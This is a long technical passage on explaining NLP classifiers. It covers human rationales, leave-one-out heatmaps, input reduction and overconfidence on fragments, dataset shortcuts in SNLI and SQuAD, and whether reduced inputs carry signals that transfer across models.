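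Rationales can also be incomplete. According to *ERASER*, the rationales in its datasets generally contain enough evidence for the label, but not necessarily all of it. A person who marks only "dull" in "dull and tedious film" has given a good reason for "negative". Input reduction left "tedious", an equally good reason, but its token F1 against this rationale would be zero. *ERASER* therefore includes complete rationales for at least part of the test data in some datasets.

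Two people with the same reasons may mark different words. In the example about thin plots and flat jokes, a second person might mark "plot is thin" and "jokes fall flat". These six words include all three that the first person marked, but their token F1 is only 0.67, the same as the heatmap's score at a threshold of 0.10. A method's agreement score therefore means little unless we also know how well people agree with each other.

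The rule for combining annotators' word choices can also change how methods compare. When Pham and colleagues required three annotators rather than two to agree on a word in e-SNLI, leave-one-out's lead over marginalization in token F1 grew from 0.02 to 0.06.

Pooling annotators' choices could also hide systematic differences, for example if older and younger people tend to mark different words. The groups in the HateXplain comparison are the people the posts target, not the people who marked the words, so it doesn't test for such differences.

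A rationale that convinces a person may not be enough for a model either. Kamp and colleagues measured this with four small language models on six datasets. They deleted every word outside the human rationale and calculated

confidence in the correct label for the full text − confidence in the correct label for the rationale alone.

A result near zero means the rationale is sufficient for the model. A positive result means the other words raised the probability the model gave the label, and a negative result means they lowered it. For one film review, the rationale "the greatest family-oriented" gave a higher probability of "positive" than the full text did.

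BERT's confidence generally fell when only the rationale remained, while the confidence of ModernBERT, a more recent model of similar size, generally rose. Part of this difference may come from the test, because deleting words produces unnatural text, which may affect the two models differently. However, replacing the words with masks or random embeddings instead of deleting them produced similar results.

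On HateXplain, Kamp and colleagues also compared the words that at least one annotator marked to those that all annotators marked. The larger set was closer to sufficient for all four models. They conclude that words on which annotators disagree can still be informative, although a larger selection will usually preserve more of the original prediction anyway.

The human rationale for a text does not depend on the model. If BERT needs words outside the rationale and ModernBERT does not, a faithful method should give different attributions for the two models. At least one set of attributions must then differ from the words people marked.

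## Why heatmaps look sensible while reduced inputs do not

Feng and colleagues found that the words left after input reduction are often not the ones a leave-one-out heatmap highlights, even though both methods use the same score. They offered two reasons. A word's score can change sharply when another word is removed, so the two methods select different words. Models are also overconfident on fragments, so the words left at the end can be meaningless.

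### One deletion or many

A leave-one-out heatmap of "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" shows the results of deleting each of the nine words separately from the intact question. There are 511 ways to delete at least one of the words, so the heatmap shows how the model responds to only a small share of the possible reduced questions, the ones closest to normal text.

Input reduction uses those nine results only to choose which word to delete first. It then scores the remaining eight words as a new, shorter question, deletes one, and repeats. Once three words remain, the scores describe how the model handles a three-word fragment, which may have little to do with how it handles the full question. A word deleted early never returns, even if it would have scored highly later.

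### How one deletion changes another word's score

In "dull and tedious film", deleting "dull" lowers the confidence in "negative" by only 0.02, but it raises the score of "tedious" from 0.03 to 0.53. The interaction between two words i and j measures this change:

I = f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | x₋ᵢ) − f(ŷ | x₋ⱼ) + f(ŷ | x₋ᵢⱼ),

where x₋ᵢⱼ is the text without either word. For the two adjectives it is 0.95 − 0.93 − 0.92 + 0.40 = −0.50. Once word i is gone, the score of word j is its old score minus the interaction, here 0.03 + 0.50 = 0.53.

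A negative interaction between words means that they are redundant, and a positive one means that they work together. Suppose a model's confidence in the label "positive" is 0.90 for "not bad", 0.10 for "bad", 0.40 for "not" and 0.50 for an empty text. Adding "bad" raises the confidence by 0.50 when "not" is present but lowers it by 0.40 when "not" is absent. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 0.90.

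A leave-one-out heatmap contains no information about interactions. The next table compares the model from the "dull and tedious" example with a second invented model.

| Text | Confidence of model A | Confidence of model B |
|---|---|---|
| dull and tedious film | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| and tedious film | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| dull and film | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| and film | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The adjectives have the same scores in both models. But model A needs at least one of them to predict "negative", while model B predicts it without either, so the difference appears only when both words are deleted.

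Real models show this kind of redundancy. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which introduces a method for measuring interactions, describes reviews with several negative words, where each one gets less negative attribution than it would alone.

### Shifting heatmaps

Feng and colleagues use "first-order sensitivity" for how much small input changes affect the prediction, and "second-order sensitivity" for how much they affect the word scores. When a model has low first-order but high second-order sensitivity to a word, as with "dull", deleting that word barely changes the prediction but shifts the heatmap.

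The main example is a SQuAD question, "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" In the passage, Death Wish Coffee wins a free commercial over nine other contenders. Input reduction first deletes "contest", and "advertisement" then has the highest importance score of the remaining words. After input reduction deletes "QuickBooks", "advertisement" has the lowest score and is deleted next, leaving "What company won free due to?" A few steps later the question is "What won due to".

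A person would probably find "advertisement" more useful once "QuickBooks" is removed, since either word helps identify the contest. The model instead ranked "advertisement" lower. If the score of "advertisement" fell, rather than other words' scores rising past it, the model was treating the two words as a combination, like "not" and "bad".

The idea of second-order sensitivity comes from research on images. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for tiny changes to a picture that keep its label but move the important pixels elsewhere. If S is the model's score for a label and δ is a small change to the input x, the gradient changes by

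∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ,

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives. In a linear model H is zero, so the gradient is the same for every input. In a deep network it can be large even where the gradient is small. Deleting a word is not a small change, so for text the interaction is the more exact measure.

Random changes to the pixels, too small to notice, disturbed the scores. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Feng and colleagues point out that removing the word that seems to matter least is enough to shift their own heatmaps, without any search for harmful changes.

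For text, *Mitigating the Inconsistency Between Word Saliency and Model Confidence* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, 2022) measures how far the other words move in the ranking after a deletion. The table gives the average squared change in rank when words are ranked by gradient scores.

| Model and dataset | After removing an important word | After removing an unimportant word |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, news topics | 51.35 | 33.22 |
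| LSTM, short film reviews | 9.20 | 7.18 |
| BERT, news topics | 27.58 | 27.10 |
| BERT, short film reviews | 10.94 | 11.77 |

For BERT, removing an unimportant word changes the ranking about as much as removing an important one. A value of 27 corresponds to a typical move of about five places. But much of this movement may be among words with nearly equal low scores, where a change of rank means little.

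A heatmap can shift and still be correct. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the gradient correctly describes the network at both inputs, and that the network's behavior changes abruptly between them. That change may not be a fault in the network. Model A should give "tedious" a higher score once "dull" is gone, because "tedious" is then the only reason left for the label.

### Confidence on fragments

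Reduction ends in nonsense when the model's prediction stays the same even after every informative word is removed, as with model B. With model A, reduction ends in "tedious", which a reader would accept, so shifting scores don't explain the nonsense.

Feng and colleagues attribute this to the way models learn. Standard training, known as maximum likelihood, adjusts the model to increase

Σ log f(y | x), summed over the training texts x with their correct labels y.

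All of these texts are complete, so no term in the sum rewards the model for being unsure about "did". The gap is especially clear in SQuAD, where every training question has an answer in the passage, so the model has no training examples of questions it should reject. A later version, SQuAD 2.0, adds unanswerable questions. The model's behaviour on fragments is therefore a side effect of what it learned from whole sentences.

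Researchers on image classification use the term "rubbish examples" for inputs like these, which a model classifies confidently but a person would not assign to any class. Feng and colleagues note that rubbish images usually start as pure noise, far from any real picture, whereas a question may become rubbish after losing a single word, as the Broncos question does.

A narrower explanation is that models overfit late in training. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer image classifier. As its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, the probabilities it gave to the correct labels got worse, so it gained accuracy at the expense of realistic confidence.

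If overfitting late in training caused the strange fragments, earlier versions of the model should leave more sensible ones. Feng and colleagues saved their SQuAD model after every pass through the training data and ran input reduction on each version. The earlier versions gave similar results, so stopping training sooner would not fix the problem. This fits the view that the training objective is at fault, since it doesn't cover fragments at any stage of training. The test doesn't rule out other causes, though, and *Revisiting Pathologies of Neural Models under Input Reduction* (Kruengkrai and Yamagishi, 2023) found similar fragments in models that were not overconfident.

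High confidence after many deletions can also be reasonable, because the remaining words may still support the prediction. Zhan and colleagues deleted up to 15 of the highest-scoring words from news texts, and an LSTM's confidence in the topic mostly stayed above 0.8. They suggest that the model's internal representation of a text barely changes when important words are removed. In one of their examples, BERT remains almost certain that a review is positive after "wry" and "rough" are deleted. However, the review also calls the film "engrossing", so a person would probably stay confident too.

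### Why recalibration does not help

Developers usually correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the scores that go into the softmax by a number T, the temperature. They choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out examples. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence.

Suppose a two-label model assigns scores of 2 and 0 to a full text, and 3 and 0 to a fragment of it. Its confidence is 0.88 on the text and 0.95 on the fragment. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 lowers these to 0.73 and 0.82, but the fragment still gets the higher confidence and neither predicted label changes.

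Temperature scaling does not change the predicted label, and input reduction stops only when the label changes, so any fragment that kept the label before scaling also keeps it afterwards. With two labels and exact leave-one-out scores, the order of deletion and the heatmap's ranking of words also stay the same, because scaling does not change how the shortened texts rank by confidence. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, tried leave-one-out with temperature scaling and found no improvement in the heatmaps.

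Another limitation is that Guo and colleagues assume the held-out examples come from the same source as the texts the model will later process, which is not true of fragments. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) replaces the single temperature with one predicted for each input. This could lower the confidence on fragments specifically, but it still can't change an input's label, because it divides all of that input's scores by the same positive number.

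Wallace and colleagues replaced confidence in the leave-one-out formula with a measure they called conformity. They stored the network's internal representations of all its training examples at several layers, then found the 75 nearest to the new text at each layer. Conformity is the share of these neighbours with the predicted label. On SST, using conformity highlighted an average of 3.65 words per sentence, compared with 5.79 for confidence, and the selections looked cleaner to the researchers.

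They also inserted "terribly" before positive adjectives, as in "terribly impressive", in 66 reviews. Confidence usually ranked "terribly" as the most or second most negative word, while conformity ranked it around eighth. The conformity ranking looks more sensible, but it describes a classifier that predicts by a vote among neighbours. If removing "terribly" raises the original model's confidence, the odd-looking heatmap is accurate for that model. Conformity doesn't solve redundancy either. It might give no word a significant score in a review that praises a film in four different ways.

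### Training the model to be unsure

Since standard training leaves fragments out, Feng and colleagues put them in. They ran input reduction on every training example, collected all the shortest reduced inputs, and continued training the model to increase

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃)).

The left sum covers the normal examples, and the right sum the reduced inputs x̃. H is the entropy, −Σ p log p over the labels, which is largest when all labels are equally likely. With three labels and natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, and three equal probabilities have an entropy of 1.10. The number λ, which sets how much the entropy counts, was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA.

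| Dataset | Reduced length before | Reduced length after | Model accuracy before | Model accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71 | 85.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61 | 61.54 |

Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, and the reduced inputs got longer. The Tesla question, which had shrunk to "did" with a model confidence of 0.91, now shrinks to "spend Astor money on?" with a confidence of 0.52. "Who did the Broncos defeat in the AFC Championship game?" becomes "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game", which a person could answer from the passage.

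The fragments are longer partly because the training targets the output of input reduction and the evaluation then runs input reduction again. When the model spreads its probability more evenly over the labels, deleting another word can more easily change the predicted label, so the reduction stops sooner.

As a check, Feng and colleagues repeated the training with fragments of the same lengths made by random deletion. This improved neither accuracy nor the length of the reduced inputs. Perhaps the model's confidence was already low on most random fragments, so the entropy term had little effect. In image classification, however, Carter and colleagues found that hiding random parts of the input during training helped reduce confident predictions on meaningless pixels.

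More independent evidence comes from people. Feng and colleagues repeated their two crowd-worker experiments with the new reduced inputs.

| Task | People's score before | People's score after | Preferred to random before (%) | Preferred to random after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 31.72 | 51.61 | 53.70 | 62.75 |
| VQA | 40.60 | 51.85 | 61.60 | 61.88 |
| SNLI, entailment | 27.66 | 32.37 | 42.31 | 50.62 |
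| SNLI, neutral | 52.66 | 50.50 | 50.64 | 58.94 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 60.60 | 63.90 | 49.87 | 56.92 |

The gain of 20 points on SQuAD closes about two-fifths of the gap between reduced and original questions, and the gain on VQA closes about a third. The evidence from SNLI is much weaker, because the three scores add up to 147% after the training, compared with 141% before it and 208% for the original pairs.

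Some of the gain on SQuAD may come from people seeing five words instead of two. But in the preference test, which controls for length, people did prefer the reduced SQuAD questions to random ones. On VQA the preference barely changed, so the better answers may be due mostly to the extra words.

Entropy training seems less effective on single texts. Zhan and colleagues applied it to four models on three datasets of news and reviews, and counted how many low-scoring words they could delete before the label changed. For BERT, the training changed the average count by less than 0.3 words on each dataset. A short fragment of a review can justify the review's label, so there may have been less for the training to correct. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi report that training on reduced inputs can make a model's confidence on normal inputs less accurate.

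### Which faults a heatmap can reveal

In the Broncos example, the low score of "Broncos" correctly describes a faulty model, so Feng and colleagues don't blame leave-one-out. A developer who notices that "Broncos" is uncoloured in the heatmap can find this fault without reducing the input.

Leave-one-out misses faults that appear only when more than one word is deleted. Model B has such a fault, yet its heatmap is identical to that of the sensible model A. A heatmap can therefore look reasonable and show every single-word effect correctly even when the model would make the same prediction without any of the highlighted words.

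Interaction scores can detect some of these faults. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a test with invented words planted in a classifier's training data. One word decided a label alone, either of two words was enough for another label, and two more words decided a third label only when both appeared. An index that averages a pair's interaction over many selections of the other words identified these roles with an average F1 score of 0.901 across role types.

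A pairwise index would also distinguish model A from model B. However, it may miss the redundancy in a review that makes the same point four times, where the prediction changes only after all four words are deleted. Input reduction can detect this because it keeps deleting words, but it follows only a few of the possible deletion orders, and the fragments it tests become less like normal text at every step.

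## What the mismatch shows about the features models use

Input reduction showed that a SQuAD model can give the right answer to the single word "did". It did not show whether the model relies on equally little when it reads the full question. There are three competing explanations:

- Odd inputs: training never taught the model what to do with fragments, so its answers to them are accidents that reveal little about how it handles whole sentences. The overconfidence account that Feng and colleagues favour is of this kind.
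- Shortcuts: the dataset contains cues that predict the label without being a reason for it. The model learned these cues, and they survive in the fragments.
- Hidden signals: the fragments contain information that really does predict the answer, in other datasets too, but people don't recognise it.

A developer could mostly ignore the fragments if odd inputs fully explained them. But a model that depends on shortcuts will fail on data without them, and a model that uses hidden signals may get worse if trained to ignore those signals. The explanations also predict different experimental results.

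| Experiment | Odd inputs | Shortcuts | Hidden signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model again from a different random start | Different fragments | Similar fragments | Similar fragments |
| Give the fragments to a model trained on another dataset | Fails | Fails, unless the datasets share the cue | Works |
| Train a new model on fragments alone | Learns little | Works on the same dataset | Works on other datasets too |
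| Train the model to be unsure about fragments | Little change on normal inputs | Better on other datasets | Worse on other datasets |

These are tendencies, not strict predictions. For example, two networks with the same design might mishandle fragments in the same way, and a model can use shortcuts and hidden signals together.

### Clues in the hypothesis

The clearest evidence of shortcuts comes from SNLI, whose writers had to write one hypothesis per label for each photo caption. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, argue that the writers fell into time-saving habits. To contradict a caption, they often used a negation such as "nobody" or a stock word such as "sleeping". For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses, they added a purpose or a cause,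 which made the sentences longer. Half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral. The example in the writers' instructions may have encouraged these habits, since it includes "animals", "outdoors" and the purpose "to catch a stick".

A partial-input baseline measures how much such habits reveal about the correct label. Researchers remove one part of every example, train a new model on the rest and test it on examples cut in the same way. Two studies did this by removing the premise. Gururangan and colleagues used a simple classifier that uses only words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used an LSTM in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. The table gives both models' accuracy in per cent on SNLI and on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with premises from sources such as fiction, letters and telephone calls.

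| Dataset | Always guessing the most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Individual clues are rare. None of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI appears in more than 3.2% of contradictory hypotheses, so the classifiers must use many different clues.

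Poliak and colleagues tested a model given only the hypothesis on ten datasets. On six, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written specifically for them. On the other four, the model learned nothing useful from the hypothesis and gave every example the same label.

New models can still learn the cues in SNLI. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top contradiction words for a model given only the hypothesis. The paper's training method gives less weight to pairs that such a model can solve, and it raised accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 percentage points. A small gain is unsurprising because the test pairs contain the same cues, so using them improves a model's accuracy.

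### Reading comprehension with a part missing

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran similar tests on question answering. They made the question useless by pairing each passage with a randomly chosen question. To make the passage useless, they replaced its text with random words and put the candidate answers at random positions among them. The table shows some of their results. The SQuAD scores are F1 and the others are accuracy in per cent.

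| Dataset | Both parts | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Who-did-What (news articles) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN (news articles) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

On the Children's Book Test, where the "question" is a sentence with a word missing, one model was slightly better at guessing verbs without the preceding story. On SQuAD, the model did much worse when either the question or the passage was removed, and Kaushik and Lipton call the dataset unusually well designed. This is a problem for the shortcut explanation, because SQuAD is also the dataset where questions can be cut down to words like "did" without changing the model's answer.

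### What a partial-input baseline proves

A partial-input baseline is a separate model that can use only the cues in its part of the input. A model that sees both the premise and the hypothesis may use different evidence, so the SNLI results don't show that such models ignore the premise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of tests for locating errors made by AI agents, states the general rule that a successful baseline shows that a cue exists, not that models use it.

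The accuracy figures also rule out a model that never uses the premise. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, trained a BERT classifier that scored 88.3% on full SNLI pairs and 70.1% on hypotheses alone. If no hypothesis-only model can do much better than 70%, the full model must use the premise in at least 18 of every 100 pairs. In the rest, the premise and the cue may both support the label, as "dull" and "tedious" both supported "negative", and we can't tell from the baseline which of the two the full model relies on.

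Gururangan and colleagues tried to find out by splitting the SNLI test set into easy pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. They then tested three models that read both sentences.

| Model | All pairs (%) | Easy pairs (%) | Hard pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 |

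They conclude that the models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The gap of about 20 points fits that conclusion, but the models' accuracy on the hard pairs is evidence against it. The hypothesis-only classifier got every hard pair wrong by definition, so a model that only followed the same cues would score close to zero. These models scored around 70%, so they usually used other information. Hard pairs may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to cues, such as ambiguous wording.

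A more direct test keeps the hypothesis, changes the premise so that the correct label changes, and checks whether the prediction changes too. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Srikanth and Rudinger with proposing altered examples to study whether models given the full input rely on the hypothesis alone.

A failed baseline doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. Feng and colleagues (2019) built a version of SNLI with one code word added to each premise and another to each hypothesis. A and B together meant entailment, A and F contradiction, and A and D neutral, with six more combinations arranged so that no single code word identified a label. A model that sees both sentences can score 100% by memorising the nine combinations, but the code words don't help a model that sees only one sentence.

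They found a natural equivalent in the real SNLI. When they also gave the hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved about 15% of the pairs it had missed. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", that noun was "camera", and the model now correctly predicted a contradiction. Similar training examples described children smiling at a camera.

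SQuAD could contain shortcuts of this kind, which rely on one word of the question and something in the passage. For example, if a passage mentions only one date, the word "when" may be enough to find the answer. Kaushik and Lipton's baselines would not detect such shortcuts because they remove either the whole question or the whole passage.

### Do fragments recur?

Longpre and colleagues tested the explanations more directly by comparing fragments from different models. They trained question-answering models on six datasets and reduced 2,000 questions from each. For comparison, they deleted words at random from the original questions until each was as short as its reduced version.

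They measured how similar two fragments X and Y are with a form of Jaccard similarity that handles repeated words:

similarity = Σ min(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) / Σ max(Xᵢ, Yᵢ),

where Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the numbers of times word i appears in each fragment. "What won" and "What company won" share two of three words, so their similarity is 0.67. The table gives averages for SQuAD questions.

| Source of the two fragments | Similarity (%) | Identical fragments (%) |
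|---|---|---|
| Same type of model, different random starts | 57.1 | 33.6 |
| DrQA and BERT | 32.1 | 9.9 |
| BERT and XLNet | 29.8 | 9.9 |
| DrQA and XLNet | 26.0 | 7.2 |
| Random deletion | 13.8 | 0.9 |

The fragments are therefore not just accidents of one training run. Fragments from different types of model are much less similar to each other, but still about twice as similar as random fragments.

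Training on large amounts of general text did not help. BERT and XLNet reduced questions to an average of one to three tokens on all six datasets, and BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original for 85% of SQuAD questions. Longpre and colleagues treat these results as evidence against the overconfidence explanation, because earlier studies had found pretrained models to be better calibrated, even on unfamiliar data. However, this better calibration may not extend to fragments, and the 85% figure could equally be evidence that BERT is overconfident on them.

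Models trained on different datasets also produced similar fragments. When BERT models trained on the other five datasets reduced SQuAD questions, their fragments had an average similarity of 35.0% to those of the SQuAD model, compared with 12.8% for random fragments. The pattern was weaker on SearchQA, a set of quiz-show questions, where the average was 16.0%, compared with 11.6% for random fragments. In one XLNet comparison on SearchQA, the random fragments were more similar than the other model's.

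### Fragments that work for other models

Even if two models reduce a question to different words, one may still be able to use the words the other kept. Longpre and colleagues tested this by taking SQuAD questions reduced by a model trained on SQuAD and giving them to BERT models trained on other datasets. The scores are F1. The last column, calculated from them, shows how far the reduced questions close the gap between random words and the full question.

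| Model trained on | Full question | Reduced question | Random words | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 78.2 | 61.3 | 22.8 | 70% |
| Natural Questions | 75.3 | 55.2 | 23.3 | 61% |
| HotpotQA | 71.5 | 49.5 | 21.1 | 56% |
| TriviaQA | 54.6 | 34.3 | 15.2 | 48% |
| SearchQA | 40.3 | 24.8 | 11.9 | 46% |

Across all combinations of datasets, the reduced questions closed 46.6% of the gap on average. A flaw found only in SQuAD could not explain this, because the other models never trained on SQuAD.

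Longpre and colleagues also trained models to make uncertain predictions on reduced questions, using a simpler version of the entropy training that Feng and colleagues had introduced. If models' answers to reduced questions reflected harmful shortcuts, this training should have improved performance on other datasets. Instead, the average F1 fell by 2.7 points on other datasets, by 0.2 on the dataset the model was trained on, and by 0.6 on Adversarial SQuAD, which adds misleading sentences to the passages.

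Results varied widely around the averages. The model trained on SearchQA lost 5.9 points on other datasets, while the one trained on SQuAD lost 1.5 (margin of error 2.3) and gained 3.1 on Adversarial SQuAD. The training may also have done harm unrelated to hidden signals, because it teaches a model to give low-confidence answers when the input has "who" or "when" and few other words, although these words are useful in any question. Repeating the training with random fragments would show how much of the loss comes from this side effect.

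Longpre and colleagues conclude that the fragments may reflect useful signals that people can't interpret, and that poor calibration, lack of pretraining and flaws in particular datasets do not explain the fragments.

### The problem of the empty question

Their own data suggest another possibility, because 40% of the reduced SQuAD questions were empty. An empty question contains no hidden signal, so the model must have chosen those answers from the passage.

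A model could learn to do this from any of the six datasets. Longpre and colleagues used versions in which, as in SQuAD, every question has an answer in the passage. Training on such data can teach a model which names, dates or phrases people tend to ask about. This is a shortcut, because a phrase people often ask about isn't necessarily the answer to a particular question. But the shortcut would work on all six datasets, so a model that relied on it would still pass a test of transfer between them.

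A model trained on SNLI learned a shortcut that also works on another dataset. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained a BERT model on SNLI hypotheses alone. The model correctly labelled 72% of the SNLI test hypotheses and 88% of the hypotheses GPT-4 wrote for a new dataset. It saw no premises in either test, so the cues it had learned from human writers must also appear in GPT-4's sentences.

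However, the figure of 40% is hard to reconcile with other results in the same paper. Each random fragment has the same length as a reduced question, so if the reduced question is empty, the random fragment should be too. Even if the two models emptied unrelated sets of questions, both random fragments would be empty, and therefore identical, in 16% of cases (0.4 × 0.4), but only 0.9% of the random fragments were identical.

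The SQuAD model's F1 on random fragments is also too low to fit the 40% figure. The model scored 87.7 on full questions, and it should keep its original answer whenever the question is empty. If 40% of the questions are empty and the model is about as accurate on those as on the rest, they alone would give it an F1 of about 35 (0.4 × 87.7), but it scored 26.4. Kaushik and Lipton's passage-only model, which was of a different type, scored 14.8. The 40% may come from a different set of questions or a different way of counting.

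If the random counterparts were empty too, empty questions could not explain the transfer, because a model would give the same answer to both versions. The transfer would have to come from the words that remain. In SQuAD, the most common of these were "what", "?", "who", "how" and "when". Longpre and colleagues point out that these are also common in full questions, so their contribution is hard to measure. But in every dataset, "who" questions call for a person and "when" questions call for a time, a pattern that people use as well as models.

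Other leftover words match text near the answer in the passage. When asked to name the United Kingdom's only remaining news cinema, BERT answers "Classic", and it gives the same answer when the question is reduced to "news". In the passage, "Classic" comes just before a description of the country's last surviving news cinema. Longpre and colleagues call the reduced question nonsensical, but a person who had to guess might look for "news" in the passage and find the same answer.

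The transfer results are strong evidence that fragments are not accidents of a single model or dataset. But a mixture of answer types, word matching and likely answers could produce the same results, so they are much weaker evidence that models use signals people can't recognise.

### Reduced hypotheses in a second model

SNLI provides similar evidence. Feng and colleagues took 50 reduced inputs for each label from the BiMPM model and gave them to the Decomposable Attention Model, which made the same prediction for 122 of the 150 inputs (81.3%).

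Both models were trained on SNLI, so the cues that Gururangan and colleagues found in that dataset could explain much of this agreement. The intact premise may also have contributed to it. Without a comparison with random fragments of the same length, we can't say how much the choice of words mattered.

### Image models and five per cent of the pixels

The idea of hidden signals comes partly from research on images. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a model labels it differently. Longpre and colleagues compare their findings with those of Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), who argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such changes work because models use non-robust features. These patterns predict the label, but a tiny change can disrupt them. On this view, the model is using information that people don't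 see, rather than malfunctioning.

Carter and colleagues tested whether parts of pictures that look meaningless contain real information. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and kept the 5% of pixels in each picture that best preserved the model's prediction. They then trained new models on these pixels alone. The table gives results for one type of network, ResNet20.

| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy (%) |
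|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 92.5 |
| Full | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5 |
| Full | Random 5% of pixels | 10.0 |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5 |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 50.3 |

Four people who tried to classify 100 such pictures from the selected pixels got 19.2% right. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns, because a new model could learn from them and classify pictures it had never seen. They call a model's reliance on such patterns overinterpretation. A model trained to resist adversarial examples had the same problem, so removing non-robust features does not seem enough to prevent it.

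Another possible explanation for the training result is that the new models may have learned to read the original model's prediction from the positions of the remaining pixels. That prediction determined which pixels to keep in both the training and test pictures. On blurred and otherwise damaged pictures, the original model scored 70.65% from its selected pixels, and five new models averaged 70.58%, with a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.52 for models trained on full pictures. Such close agreement suggests that the new models were partly copying the original one. The random pixels don't reveal this prediction, and their 50.3% score shows that even an arbitrary 5% of a picture contains a good deal of information.

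Unlike the text fragments, the selected pixels did not work for other models that had already been trained. One ResNet18 network classified images from its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second copy trained from a different random start reached only 25.8% on the same pixels. Two other types of network reached 29.2% and 27.5%. Carter and colleagues infer that a dataset contains many different patterns and that each model learns its own subset of them.

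Text and images may differ because a ten-word question has few possible one-word or two-word fragments, while there are vastly more ways to choose 5% of the pixels in a picture. The words that remain in a question will also often include common ones such as "what". Another possible reason is that the text models still saw the whole passage or premise, while the image models saw only the selected pixels.

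Nobody yet knows whether the patterns in text fragments are as widespread as Carter and colleagues believe pixel patterns are. They note that Feng and colleagues did not check whether the fragments reflect a statistical property of the dataset. Training a new model on reduced questions would be the closest equivalent to the pixel test, but the choice of words could reveal the original model's answer, just as the choice of pixels could.

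### Shortened prompts for language models

The question also arises for large language models, because people write prompts for them in many shortened styles. Alfageeh and colleagues used delta debugging to shorten a worked example, which removed 65.3% of its characters on average. Their averages for individual parts of the example show how much of each part remained.

| Part of the example | Characters removed (%) |
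|---|---|
| Labels for the programming instructions, such as "P1" | 42.6 |
| Text of the individual requirements | 45.5 |
| Logical expressions | 50.6 |
| Labels for the requirements, such as "C1" | 53.6 |
| Notes on how one instruction relates to the next | 72.6 |

Even the labels and logical expressions lost about half their characters, though a person might still recognise the rest as a template for the output format.

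The researchers also tested whether the shortened examples worked for other models. With output randomness set to zero, 22 of 30 combinations produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. If the eight failures count as zero, the average falls to 57%. Shorter examples tended to work less well on other models. Qwen-2.5-32B produced an example of about 63 tokens that worked for none of the other five models. At a higher randomness setting, its example kept about 97 tokens and worked for all five, with an average accuracy of 93.4%. Alfageeh and colleagues suggest that heavy shortening removes information that other models need. The shortest prompts therefore seem to depend on quirks of one model.

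However, all the results come from one 1,749-character example, two test cases and one output format. The researchers also measured accuracy on the same two test cases they had used to guide the shortening, so the study doesn't show whether the shortened examples would work for new instructions.

*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks, including maths problems, questions about passages and science quizzes. The researchers removed words from the questions by part of speech and gave the shortened questions to eight language models. The mildest version removed function words such as "the", "of", "and" and "should". This lowered accuracy, and most commercial models wrote longer answers. GPT-5.4 added an average of 18 tokens and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 13, while GPT-4o added almost none.

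A stricter version kept only nouns, verbs and numbers, which are mostly the kinds of words people mark as evidence. Accuracy fell further as the shortening became stricter, to below 10% in the worst cases. So the words that look important to people are often not enough for a language model. They may not be enough for people either, since a maths problem can become ambiguous without "than" or "each".

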